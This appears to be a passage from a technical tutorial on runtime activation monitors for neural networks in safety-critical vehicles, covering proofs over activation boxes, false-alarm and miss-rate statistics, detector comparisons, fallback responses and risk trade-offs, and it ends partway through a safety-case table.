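In assume-guarantee verification, an engineer proves a property of one part of a system under an assumption about its inputs, and separately ensures that the assumption holds. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) use an activation monitor to check the assumption at runtime. Let f be the earlier layers, g the later layers, B the monitor's box and R the set of dangerous outputs.

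- Before deployment, a verifier shows that g(n) is outside R for every n in B.
- At runtime, the monitor accepts an input x only if f(x) is in B.

Together these give

the monitor accepts x ⟹ g(f(x)) ∉ R.

The argument is the same as for the table index and the sensor range in ordinary software. The proof holds even though B came from a finite sample, because the monitor rejects everything outside B. The verifier also doesn't have to analyze the pixels or the earlier layers, which account for most of the difficulty.

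In the two-neuron example, the box for class A is [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. If the rest of the network computes 2n₁ − n₂, its smallest possible output over this box is 0.6 − 0.51 = 0.09 and its largest is 1.04 − 0.45 = 0.59. If the output is a steering command and negative values steer left, the network cannot steer left on any input that the monitor accepts.

The four recorded points give outputs only between 0.15 and 0.56. The box allows more because of its empty corners. Cheng and colleagues also found boxes too coarse for useful proofs, so in some cases they recorded the smallest and largest difference between adjacent neurons as well. In the example, n₂ − n₁ lies between −0.04 and 0.15. Since

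2n₁ − n₂ = n₁ − (n₂ − n₁),

the output lies between 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 and 0.52 + 0.04 = 0.56, which is exact here. For 40 neurons, the differences increase storage from 80 numbers to 158, far fewer than an octagon needs. The order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, however, so the recorded differences may leave out the relation that a proof needs.

### Properties that depend on the scene

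Most useful properties apply only to certain scenes, such as "if the road bends sharply to the right, do not steer far to the left". Nobody can write "the road bends sharply to the right" as a condition on pixels. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a small additional network h, which takes the activations in the monitored layer as input and predicts whether the image shows such a bend. The verifier then searches the box for activations for which h predicts a bend and the output is dangerous.

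If h fails to recognise a bend, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows the property and h misses it, and they claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the images used to train h are also safe. This figure can be misleading. If 5 per cent of images show a sharp bend and h misses a tenth of those, γ is 0.5 per cent and the guarantee has a probability of 99.5 per cent, even though it leaves out one sharp bend in ten. The miss rate among images that show the property is more useful.

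They applied the method to an Audi network that serves as a standby for the main system and computes the next waypoint and the car's orientation. The training data came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany and covered different weather and lanes. They say the box has to come from recorded images because verification that starts from every possible combination of pixel values always finds counterexamples, but these are images without texture, which experts reject as impossible on a road.

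With the recorded bounds, they could prove that the network never suggests steering far left when h classifies the road as bending right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason. For other properties, such as whether there is traffic in the next lane, h was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. The last layers of a network tend to discard information that the output does not need, so a property of the scene may no longer be recognisable from those layers.

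### What follows when the monitor accepts

An accepted input cannot produce an output in R, even if the input is unlike anything in the training data. This guarantee is sound, but the output can still be wrong. For example, the network could output 0.1 when the correct steering command is 0.5, because both values are within [0.09, 0.59]. A photograph of something other than a road could also produce activations inside the box, and the proof would then guarantee only that the steering command is moderate.

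*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, points out that a monitor's validity generally depends on whether the representations it observes are correct. Here, the proof does not check the activations the monitor observes, or h's interpretation of them, against the actual road.

If the property is just a limit on the output, comparing each output with the limit at runtime is simpler and causes fewer false alarms. The system could also run h on each image and check the conditional property directly. The proof is still useful because it shows before deployment that the network will not make this error on inputs the monitor accepts, whereas a direct check detects the error only once the car is on the road. Cheng and colleagues also argue that a team needs the activation monitor anyway, to detect gaps in its data or a car that has left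 the conditions it was designed for. If so, the proof adds no computation at runtime.

### Choosing the size of the box

Enlarging the box reduces the monitor's false alarms, but it also admits more unfamiliar inputs and gives the verifier more activations to cover. Applying the robust construction to class A shows how quickly this can matter. The monitored neurons compute −0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂, so changes of up to ε in each input change their values by up to ε and 0.9ε, respectively.

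| ε | Stored bounds | Output 2n₁ − n₂ | "Never negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51] | [0.09, 0.59] | proved |
| 0.02 | [0.28, 0.54] × [0.432, 0.528] | [0.032, 0.648] | proved |
| 0.05 | [0.25, 0.57] × [0.405, 0.555] | [−0.055, 0.735] | not proved |
| 0.05 | the same box, with −0.075 ≤ n₂ − n₁ ≤ 0.185 | [0.065, 0.645] | proved |

The proof fails in the third row even though no training input gives a negative output when changed by at most 0.05. It fails because the box does not record the relation between the two neurons, which can be restored by storing their difference. An engineer should therefore choose ε from measured disturbances and, if the proof fails, try a more precise shape before shrinking the box. A smaller box would bring back the false alarms that the robust construction removed.

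If the proof still fails, the verifier's counterexample is a point in the box, and the engineer needs to know whether any real image could produce that point.

### Examining the corners of a box

The counterexample often lies in a corner, because a weighted sum reaches its extremes there. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, look for corners that the monitor accepts although no training input produced activations there. They call such corners unsupported. (OoD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.)

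A box for d neurons has 2ᵈ corners, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 neurons. The 60,000 training images of handwritten digits can support at most one corner in 18 million, so the method needs to prioritize among the others, starting with those furthest from all the recorded activations.

To measure the distance, it divides each neuron's range into a thin edge at either end and several parts in between. With two parts in between, the codes from bottom to top are 000, 001, 011 and 111, so neighbouring parts differ in one bit. For class A, with edges 0.02 wide for n₁ and 0.01 wide for n₂, the recorded points have these codes:

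| Activations (n₁, n₂) | Code |
|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.45) | 000 000 |
| (0.38, 0.51) | 001 111 |
| (0.40, 0.48) | 001 011 |
| (0.52, 0.48) | 111 011 |

The corner where both neurons are low, 000 000, is supported. The corners 000 111 and 111 111 each differ from a recorded code in one bit. The corner 111 000, with n₁ high and n₂ low, differs from every recorded code in at least two bits, so it comes first. The same corner raised the upper limit on the output from 0.56 to 0.59.

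The algorithm stores the recorded codes in a binary decision diagram. It subtracts them from the set of all corners, along with every code that differs from a recorded one by at most a chosen number of bits. It does this without listing the corners one by one. If the monitor has several boxes, the algorithm also discards any corner that lies well inside another box.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on networks for digits and traffic signs, with 40 and 84 monitored neurons. For each network, they took 1,000 unsupported corners and drew 10 sets of activations from each. The digit network assigned many of these a high softmax value, so it was confident in regions with no training data where the monitor would not have raised an alarm.

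They then retrained only the layers after the monitored one, so that activations from these corners would give every class the same value. The boxes remain valid because the earlier layers do not change. After retraining, the digit network gave each of its ten classes a softmax value of about 0.1 on these samples, as intended. Its accuracy on the test images barely changed, from 98.8 to 98.84 per cent. The result appears to cover only the corners used for retraining, about one in a billion of the total. Retraining also voids any earlier proof about the later layers, so the team has to run the verifier again.

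It is unclear whether real images reach these corners. Cheng and colleagues altered some training images until their activations fell into a chosen corner, which in one case changed the prediction from a correct 1 to a 4. Such images were hard to find when the edges were thin, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. For a safety-critical system, it is better to exclude a distant corner with an additional bound or smaller boxes than to assume that nothing will reach it.

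### Starting from the proof instead of the data

The boxes so far are built from recorded activations, and the verifier must then prove the property for every activation inside them. An engineer can also start with the property and look for activations that guarantee it. *Prophecy* finds an activation pattern σ in a middle layer that implies an output property B, then tries to prove that every input with property A produces σ. If both proofs succeed, A implies B and no monitor is needed. If only the proof from σ to B succeeds, a monitor can check σ at runtime, but it may reject many ordinary inputs because σ was not chosen to include them.

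*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses on/off patterns to describe the inputs for which a prediction should stay the same. Geng, Le and colleagues found that the regions verifiers can handle around single images are too small to include images from the test set. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work with patterns that cover much larger regions than small neighbourhoods of known images. Like a proof of local robustness, a proof for such a pattern does not show that the predicted class is correct.

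*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) extends the approach to robots. A small safety module receives the robot's state s and a vector z of internal (latent) features. As in the hybrid design for ACAS Xu, a verification tool divides all possible combinations of s and z into a certified region and an uncertified remainder. Outside the certified region, however, a runtime shield checks the module's action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This avoids many false alarms because an uncertified input alone does not cause an intervention. The shield does need a way to judge whether an action is safe, such as online reachability.

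## Measuring false alarms and missed failures

A proof about the later layers limits the output for any accepted input, but it does not show how often the monitor will reject a correct prediction or accept a wrong one. A team has to measure both on labelled data. A good test has four steps:

1. Define the failure that the monitor should catch.
2. Keep separate data for building, tuning and testing the monitor.
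3. Decide how many false alarms an hour the system can tolerate, and tune the monitor to that rate.
4. Run the finished monitor once on the test data, and report the misses for each type of failure.

### Defining the failure

A failure can be defined as an unfamiliar input (one unlike the training data), a wrong output, or hazardous behaviour of the whole system. The same image can count as a failure under one definition but not another. For example, if a network recognises a truck in unusually bright light, the input is unfamiliar but the output is correct. If it mistakes a truck for a bus in ordinary light, the output is wrong, but the car may still brake correctly.

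There is no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in three steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9. The tester has to choose the step at which the photographs count as unfamiliar, and that choice affects every detection rate in the test. It is much easier to tell whether an output is wrong when the data are labelled, so Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch.

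For hazardous behaviour, the team should count encounters instead of images, because the detection rate per image doesn't show how many encounters pass without a warning. Suppose a monitor catches half of the images in which the network overlooks a pedestrian. If it catches every second image of each encounter, then at 10 images a second its alarm comes at most a tenth of a second late. If it catches every image in half of the encounters and none in the rest, the car gets no warning for half of the pedestrians.

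### Why detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough

Guérin and colleagues tested how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones, which showed new classes, were blurred or otherwise altered, or contained adversarial attacks (small changes computed to make the network fail). With two networks, this gave 54 combinations. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that rejected all of those and accepted the rest.

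Even with images of new classes, which the network cannot classify correctly, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in most combinations. The missed errors were all on familiar images. With altered and attacked images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct predictions.

The share could be far worse in deployment, because unfamiliar images are usually much rarer there than in a benchmark. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3 per cent of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one.

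| Images | Errors on familiar images | Errors on unfamiliar images | Share caught by a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 familiar, 10,000 unfamiliar | 630 | 10,000 | 94% |
| 9,900 familiar, 100 unfamiliar | 624 | 100 | 14% |

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can still usefully supplement a monitor that looks for errors directly. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), adding two detectors of unfamiliar text to a guard model, which screens a language model's conversations for unsafe content, raised the average share of failures caught by 7 percentage points. An extra detector usually adds false alarms too, so a team should check whether such a gain remains at a fixed false-alarm rate.

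### Keeping the data separate

The team needs three separate sets of recordings. The first is for building the boxes, the second is for choosing the layer, the number of clusters and any threshold, and the third is for the final test. None of them should come from the network's training data. If the team changes the monitor after seeing the test results, it needs new test data.

Camera images used to build the monitor and those used to test it should come from different drives or days. Consecutive images are almost identical, so if one helps to build a box and the next is in the test set, the monitor will nearly always accept the second one, and the measured false-alarm rate will be too low. Keeping some types of failure out of the tuning data is also sensible, because testing a monitor on fog after tuning it on fog does not show whether it can detect snow.

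A box monitor should build its boxes only from predictions that the network got right, as the original monitor did. Guérin and colleagues tested this advice with one box per class. Leaving out the wrong predictions raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of alarms that pointed to real errors stayed at about 68 per cent.

The team has to repeat the work whenever it retrains the network. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the activations of individual neurons vary greatly between training runs, so the old boxes may not fit the retrained network even if its accuracy is unchanged.

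### From a rate to alarms per hour

A system that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 36 false alarms an hour.

Suppose the team wants to show that there is fewer than one an hour, so the true rate p must be below 1/36,000. If the monitor makes n independent decisions on inputs that need no alarm, the probability of seeing no false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

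n ≥ ln(20)/p, or about 3/p.

For p = 1/36,000, that is about 108,000 decisions. If the test produces any false alarms, the team needs more data to support the same claim.

| False alarms in the test | Independent decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 108,000 |
| 1 | 171,000 |
| 2 | 227,000 |

The team should choose the size of the test in advance. If the team keeps testing until the results look good enough, the confidence level is no longer 95 per cent.

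At 10 images a second, a car records 108,000 images in three hours, but they are far from independent. If the scene changes enough to count as new only once every 10 seconds, collecting 108,000 independent images takes 300 hours of driving. Benchmarks are too small to establish a low hourly rate of false alarms. A monitor that raises no false alarm on the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits could still raise about 11 an hour at 10 images a second.

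Some software reports a confidence interval that fails in exactly this case. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, describe a tool for tuning and comparing monitors that uses the standard formula

measured rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n).

If the monitor raises no false alarms during a test, the measured rate is 0 and the interval has zero width, which wrongly suggests that the true rate is known exactly, however few images were tested. The calculation above avoids this error.

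### A false-alarm bound for a single box

For a monitor with one box per class, the bound derived earlier gives an estimate before testing. A new input can raise a false alarm only by setting a new maximum or minimum on one of the d neurons. If it is exchangeable with the n recordings in the box, meaning that every order of the n + 1 points is equally likely, then

expected false-alarm rate ≤ 2d/(n + 1).

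For 84 neurons and 1,000 recordings, the bound is 168/1,001, or 16.8 per cent. If the monitor reads activations after ReLU and each neuron is zero in at least two recordings, no new input can have the sole smallest value for any neuron, so the bound halves to 8.4 per cent. Lowering the original bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 168,000 recordings per class.

The argument holds for a distribution of any shape. It also works for k boxes per class, with a bound of 2dk/(n + 1), provided that separate data determine which points belong to which box. With 40 neurons and 6,000 recordings, going from one box to five raises the bound from 1.3 to 6.7 per cent. The bound applies to the average over all the recordings the team might have drawn, so a particular monitor can do worse, and the team still has to test it.

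The network's training images are not exchangeable with new ones, because training fitted the weights to them. For example, the network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 0.25 per cent of its training images (127 of 50,000) but 6.3 per cent of the test images.

With separate recordings, keeping only correct predictions does no harm if the false-alarm rate also counts only correct predictions. But summer recordings are still not exchangeable with winter images.

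### Reporting misses

The same reasoning applies to missed failures, but there are usually far fewer data on them. If a monitor catches all 60 failures of some type, its true miss rate could still be almost 5 per cent. The on/off monitor with a tolerance of one or two bits caught 7 of about 8 misclassified stop signs, which is consistent with any detection rate from 47 to 99.7 per cent.

Many papers report precision, the share of alarms that point to a real failure, but precision depends on how common failures are in the test. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of all other inputs. In a test where half of the inputs are failures, 99 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only one input in 1,000 is a failure, 100,000 inputs produce 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so the precision is 8 per cent. Reporting the miss rate and the false-alarm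 rate separately is better, because neither changes when only the frequency of failures changes.

An average over all types of failure can also hide a serious weakness. Azeem and colleagues took a network trained on handwritten digits and tuned four monitors to detect photographs from CIFAR-10, requiring each monitor to accept at least 70 per cent of ordinary digits. The table gives the percentage of images that each monitor rejected.

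| Images | Boxes | Gaussian | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits (false alarms) | 9 | 29 | 3 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0 | 99 | 17 | 2 |
| Clothing | 1 | 91 | 51 | 14 |
| Japanese characters | 1 | 91 | 31 | 15 |
| Digits with random noise | 9 | 29 | 8 | 19 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits altered by an attack | 16 | 76 | 63 | 13 |

The Gaussian monitor is the variant mentioned earlier that uses each neuron's mean and standard deviation. Energy combines all the class scores into one number. ODIN softens the softmax values and slightly changes the input to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

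The Gaussian monitor looks best, but it also raised by far the most false alarms, and on noisy digits it did no better than rejecting 29 per cent of images at random. The box monitor did worse than chance on clothing and photographs. This result contradicts experiments by the box monitor's inventors, perhaps partly because the tool chose the settings by random search. When Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead, the box monitor was the best of the four on noisy and altered digits, except for inverted ones. Two of the tool's developers had also helped to design the Gaussian monitor, so the comparison is not fully independent.

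### Boxes against statistical detectors

Most statistical detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm above a threshold. The Mahalanobis distance is a typical example. It measures how far a point p is from the mean c of its class, taking into account how the neurons vary together:

distance = √((p − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (p − c)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the recorded activations. Applying it to class A of the two-neuron example from earlier shows what it can add:

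| Input | Activations | Box | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest training inputs | three of the four recorded points | accepts | 1.41 |
| (0.495, 0.5), almost identical to a training input | (0.301, 0.4485) | rejects | 1.45 |
| (0.6, 0.54), in the empty corner of the box | (0.312, 0.504) | accepts | 1.72 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the Mahalanobis detector classifies both new inputs correctly, while the box misclassifies both. Four points are too few to estimate a covariance matrix reliably, but the example shows why a score that accounts for correlations between neurons can rank inputs better than separate limits on each neuron.

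The disadvantage of a threshold is that it often relies on an assumed distribution. If a neuron's values follow a normal distribution, only about 0.3 per cent of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most about 11 per cent do. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues recommend using the more cautious figure rather than assuming a normal distribution without evidence.

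Statistical detectors can also be sensitive to rounding errors. Azeem and colleagues ran two versions of the Mahalanobis detector on a graphics processor and on an ordinary processor, again with a network trained on digits. They measured how often a detector ranks an unfamiliar image above a familiar one (AUROC), where guessing gives 50 per cent. For CIFAR-10 photographs, both versions scored 100 per cent on the graphics processor, but only 46 and 47 per cent on the ordinary processor. Rounding differences of about a millionth had completely changed the estimated covariance matrix. Computing each neuron's minimum and maximum does not have this problem.

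The original box monitor has no threshold, so Azeem and colleagues could not compute an AUROC for it. Their AUROC results for other detectors also need care, because the Gaussian monitor scored only 6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 photographs even though the tuned version rejected 99 per cent of them. An AUROC that far below 50 per cent usually means that the scale was read backwards.

*LoRA-BAM* (2025) uses boxes to filter questions to a fine-tuned language model. It gives the boxes a threshold by widening each side by a multiple of the corresponding neuron's standard deviation. A team can adjust the multiple to get the false-alarm rate it wants, then compare the boxes with other detectors at that same rate.

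Guérin and colleagues compared the original boxes with five statistical detectors on their 54 combinations. The boxes caught the largest share of the network's errors but not of the unfamiliar images, so the ranking depended on which of the two counted as a failure. The study did not compare the methods at equal false-alarm rates. It set the statistical detectors' thresholds to best balance missed failures against false alarms, but the boxes had no threshold to adjust.

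The box scores of Yahiaoui and colleagues allow a comparison on equal terms, although the researchers were testing their own method. The table shows the percentage of familiar images that each method rejects when it catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. ViM and SCALE are two of the strongest statistical detectors. The box scores are for the version averaged over all classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, very different | CIFAR-10, similar | ImageNet-1K, very different | ImageNet-1K, similar |
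|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 31.7 | 48.2 | 51.5 | 65.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 32.2 | 49.9 | 62.9 | 85.5 |
| ViM | 25.1 | 44.8 | 24.7 | 71.4 |
| SCALE | not reported | not reported | 16.5 | 59.8 |
| Boxes | 20.1 | 34.0 | 22.4 | 66.2 |

Boxes did best on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, while SCALE did best on the larger and more varied ImageNet. On two transformer networks, boxes ranked similar images best and ViM was slightly ahead on very different ones. No method in the table is close to usable on its own. Even the lowest figure, 16.5 per cent, would mean more than one false alarm a second at 10 decisions a second. (Papers call this measure FPR95. Some define it the other way round, as the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the monitor accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones, so a reader has to check before comparing figures.)

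There is less evidence on monitors that store on/off patterns. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a 2023 version as state of the art but gives no figures.

More elaborate analysis of activations has not yet proved more reliable. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, treats the activations in successive layers as a signal and trains a second network to predict errors from the signal's frequencies and other statistics. On CIFAR-10, three training runs with different random starting values gave AUROCs of 90.9, 50.0 and 96.2 per cent, so the second run was no better than guessing. Removing the Fourier transform, which extracts the frequencies, raised the first result to 95.8 per cent.

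The paper's main measure, the change in frequencies between layers, was only 1.9 per cent higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. If both groups follow normal distributions, that measure alone would rank a wrong prediction above a correct one only about 55 per cent of the time. The second network learned from errors in the validation set, but the paper also reports its results on that set and describes no separate test data. It does not compare the method with boxes either. These results do not justify choosing the method for a safety-critical system.

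Boxes remain a reasonable first monitor because they take little computation to run, are easy to inspect, and need no model of the distribution. However, building them can take too much memory, as it did on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Azeem and colleagues. If a team mainly needs to rank inputs by risk, it should also test a statistical detector on the same data at the same false-alarm rate, and keep whichever misses fewer of the failures that matter.

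### What image benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks usually test whether a network can name the one object in a picture, but a network that detects pedestrians also has to find the objects. Cheng and colleagues list four ways it can fail: it can overlook an object, report one that isn't there, assign the wrong class, or get the size wrong. A monitor's good score for detecting unfamiliar pictures does not show how many overlooked pedestrians it would catch.

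The unfamiliar images are also chosen for convenience. Cheng and colleagues criticise their own demonstration for using images of clothing as the only unfamiliar data for a network that recognises digits. A road camera is more likely to encounter a dirty lens, low sun or an unusual vehicle than an image from an unrelated dataset. The team should collect such cases from its own cameras and report the results for each type separately.

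Benchmark images have no order in time, so they cannot be used to measure how quickly a monitor reacts. At 20 m/s and 10 images per second, a car travels 10 metres while the monitor misses five consecutive images, and an alarm on the sixth may come too late for the car to stop. Testing whether the alarm leaves enough time for the fallback requires recorded drives or a simulation of the complete system.

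## Responding to alarms and arguing that the system is safe

An alarm helps only if the system can still do something safe in the time left. The system can reject one output, hand over to a simpler controller, stop, or ask a person. The table compares these responses for a car travelling at 20 m/s that makes 10 decisions a second and can brake at 5 m/s².

| Response | Time needed | Safe only if | Control returns when |
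|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one output and repeat the last accepted command | 0.1 s, or 2 m of travel | the old command is safe for one more step | the monitor accepts the next output |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | one control cycle to switch, then the length of the manoeuvre | the state is recoverable when the switch happens | the cause has gone and the state has a safety margin |
| Stop | 4 s, or 40 m of travel | standing still in that place is safe | a person or a self-test has found the cause |
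| Ask a person | 100 m of travel if the answer takes 5 s | the system stays safe until the answer arrives | the person gives it back |

A system can use several of these responses in turn. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests blocking or changing individual actions when a violation is local, and switching controllers when the problem is more serious.

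### Rejecting one output

The sensor check that replaced a bad reading with the last good one was a response of this kind. One rejected camera image rarely matters, but each further rejection leaves the car acting on older information. The designer should therefore limit the number of consecutive rejections. With a limit of three, the car travels at most 6 m on an old command before another response takes over.

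On a sharp bend, repeating a command even once may be wrong. A shield, like the one for the robot safety module, avoids this by replacing the unsafe action. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) contrasts shields with the enforcement monitors that security engineers use on ordinary programs. These monitors can hold back, delete or insert outputs until the sequence obeys the rule. A program that writes files can wait while this happens, but a moving car needs a steering command at every step.

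### Handing over or stopping

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a handover for an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and how far its heading is off. A simple controller uses these two numbers to steer. A monitor checks a set of rules, typically once or ten times a second, and can switch the controller from the network's estimates to those of a fallback.

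One fallback that He et al. suggest is dead reckoning, which calculates the current position from the last known position, the speed and the heading. It is available immediately, but its error grows over time. At 5 m/s, a heading error of 1 degree puts the aircraft about 5 m off course after a minute. Dead reckoning is therefore safe only for a limited time, after which the system needs another response. He et al. also list stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

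Stopping is the simplest fallback to analyse, but the vehicle needs a safe place to stop. A taxiing aircraft can stop, although not for long on a runway where others are landing. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind.

### Giving control back

If the network regains control as soon as one output passes the check, control can switch back and forth many times a second. A stricter limit for returning control to the network prevents this. A rule from He and colleagues applies the same idea to alarms. The monitor raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees and does not fall to 8 within about ten seconds, so an error that wavers between 9.9 and 10.1 degrees does not keep restarting the timer.

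The waiting time also prevents alarms for brief errors that the controller would correct anyway, but it has to suit the vehicle's speed. An aircraft travelling at 5 m/s and pointing 10 degrees off course moves almost 9 m sideways in ten seconds.

For an activation monitor, a run of accepted images is weak evidence that the problem has gone. Suppose the monitor detects a certain failure in half of the images affected by it. If its decisions were independent, it would accept 20 such images in a row only about once in a million times. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so it may accept all 20 for the same reason. The system should also check that the original cause has disappeared, for example by testing the camera for dirt, and that the fallback could take over again. Waiting longer has drawbacks, as in the example of the path-tracking robot with its long dwell time.

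### Asking a person

A person who has to take control needs time to understand the situation, so the system needs an automatic fallback until then. Advice can shorten the delay. The runtime consultant that Fisman and Sudit propose recommends the next action at every step, like a navigation system, and adjusts if the person does something else. They show that the best outcome still achievable never improves as a run continues. Advice that arrives after the violation is therefore too late. A consultant alone cannot guarantee a safe outcome, because the person can ignore it.

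In active monitoring, Lukina and colleagues ask the person to label the rejected input instead of taking control. The person sees the input and its distance from the nearest cluster. If the label shows that the network was right, the alarm was false. The monitor adapts when fewer than 90 per cent of its alarms have been correct. It moves the cluster centres to fit the new data and raises the threshold for that class:

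new threshold = old threshold + (distance − old threshold) × m/n

Here m is the number of examples the system requires before it learns a new class, and n is the number it already has for this class. Suppose m is 300, the threshold is 1 and the falsely rejected input has a distance of 1.4. The threshold rises to 1.02 if the system has 6,000 examples of the class, and to 1.4 if it has 300.

If the network was wrong, the label is added to the training data. The system retrains a copy of the network once it has enough examples of a new class, or if the copy's precision falls below 95 per cent of the original network's.

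Lukina and colleagues tested this on image streams in which about half of the inputs initially came from unknown classes. The table shows the percentage of alarms that were correct.

| Images | Active monitor | Boxes | Softmax below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 81 | 60 | 71 |
| Clothing | 74 | 54 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 61 | 53 |
| Traffic signs | 67 | 70 | 75 |
| Letters and digits | 81 | 71 | 69 |

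The active monitor did best on four of the five datasets. But for digits, it could ask a person up to 3,000 questions, or 5 per cent of the 60,000 training images. A car that processed ten images a second and asked about 5 per cent of them would ask a question every two seconds. The experiments also assume that the person always answers immediately and correctly. Retraining the digit network took 26 seconds and its monitor another 59 seconds, while rebuilding the CIFAR-10 monitor took 41 minutes. Lukina and colleagues say that time-critical systems would have to postpone such updates.

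The labels also come from a biased sample, because the person never sees the failures that the monitor misses. A false alarm can raise the threshold, but the update rule cannot lower it. Over time, the monitor may therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures, while its measured precision improves. Asking the person to also label a random sample of accepted inputs would reveal the increase in missed failures.

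### What an update does to earlier evidence

Every update changes the system that the team tested. How much evidence survives depends on what changed.

| Update | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold for a class | proofs about the network alone, and the old false-alarm rate as an upper limit | the miss rate, and any proof about all the activations that the monitor accepts |
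| Move the cluster centres | proofs about the network alone | both error rates, and any guarantee that the monitor accepts the recorded inputs |
| Replace the network's last layers | recordings from the unchanged earlier layers | proofs about the output, the network's accuracy and both error rates |
| Retrain the whole network | the fallback's proof, if the fallback does not use the network | all evidence about the network and the monitor |

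In the first row, the old false-alarm rate still applies only if the operating conditions have not changed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that a change in the data can invalidate a calibrated threshold even if the system is not yet unsafe. In Lukina and colleagues' design, the original network keeps its task and the retrained copy only assists the monitor, so proofs about the original network remain valid. For a safety-critical system, the team should collect labels in service, update a copy of the monitor offline, repeat the tests and release the result as a new version.

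### A risk sum

Suppose, for illustration, that a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 5 per cent of these errors. The monitor also raises one false alarm an hour, and the fallback causes harm once in 100,000 uses.

| Source of harm | Calculation for a million hours | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 100 × 5% | 5 |
| Fallback after false alarms | 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 | 10 |
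| Fallback after correct alarms | 95 ÷ 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Total | | 15 |

Without the monitor, there would be 100 harmful events, assuming that every dangerous error causes harm. The monitor prevents 85 of them, but two thirds of the remaining risk comes from false alarms. Making it stricter could therefore make the car more dangerous:

| Errors missed | False alarms per hour | Harm from misses | Harm from false alarms | Total |
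|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| 5% | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 8% | 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 20 | 0.1 | 20.1 |

The best setting in this table misses four times as many errors as the strictest one. A monitor that misses 5 per cent of errors would make the system worse than it would be with no monitor if it raised more than 9.5 false alarms an hour. At 10 images a second, the robust monitor from the laboratory race track would raise 45 false alarms an hour. If each triggered the fallback, false alarms alone would cause 450 harmful events in a million hours.

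A better fallback may help more than a better monitor. In the first example, halving the misses reduces the total from 15 events to 12.5, whereas a fallback that causes harm only once in a million uses reduces it to 6. A milder first response can also help. Suppose the car repeats its last command for 0.3 seconds after each alarm, and nine out of ten false alarms clear in that time. If the delay makes a further 2 per cent of the dangerous errors harmful, and repeating the command is almost harmless, misses and delays cause 7 events and false alarms about 1.

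The sum depends heavily on the fallback's harm rate, which is hard to measure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that this rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent uses without harm. Most of these would have to be simulated, so the result would depend on the simulation's accuracy. The fallback may also do worse in real emergencies than after false alarms. If it failed in one real emergency in 20, it would add almost 5 events to the total of 15. The sum also counts every harmful event equally, so a team should keep separate totals for minor collisions and deaths.

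### The claims in a safety argument

A safety argument, often called a safety case, links the claim that a system is safe to the evidence for it. For a monitored system, the argument has to cover six claims.

| Claim | What a proof can support | What needs tests or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The property is the right one | it excludes every unsafe state in the model | the model includes the hazards that occur in service |
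| The assumptions hold | what follows from them | sensor errors, braking strength, road grip |
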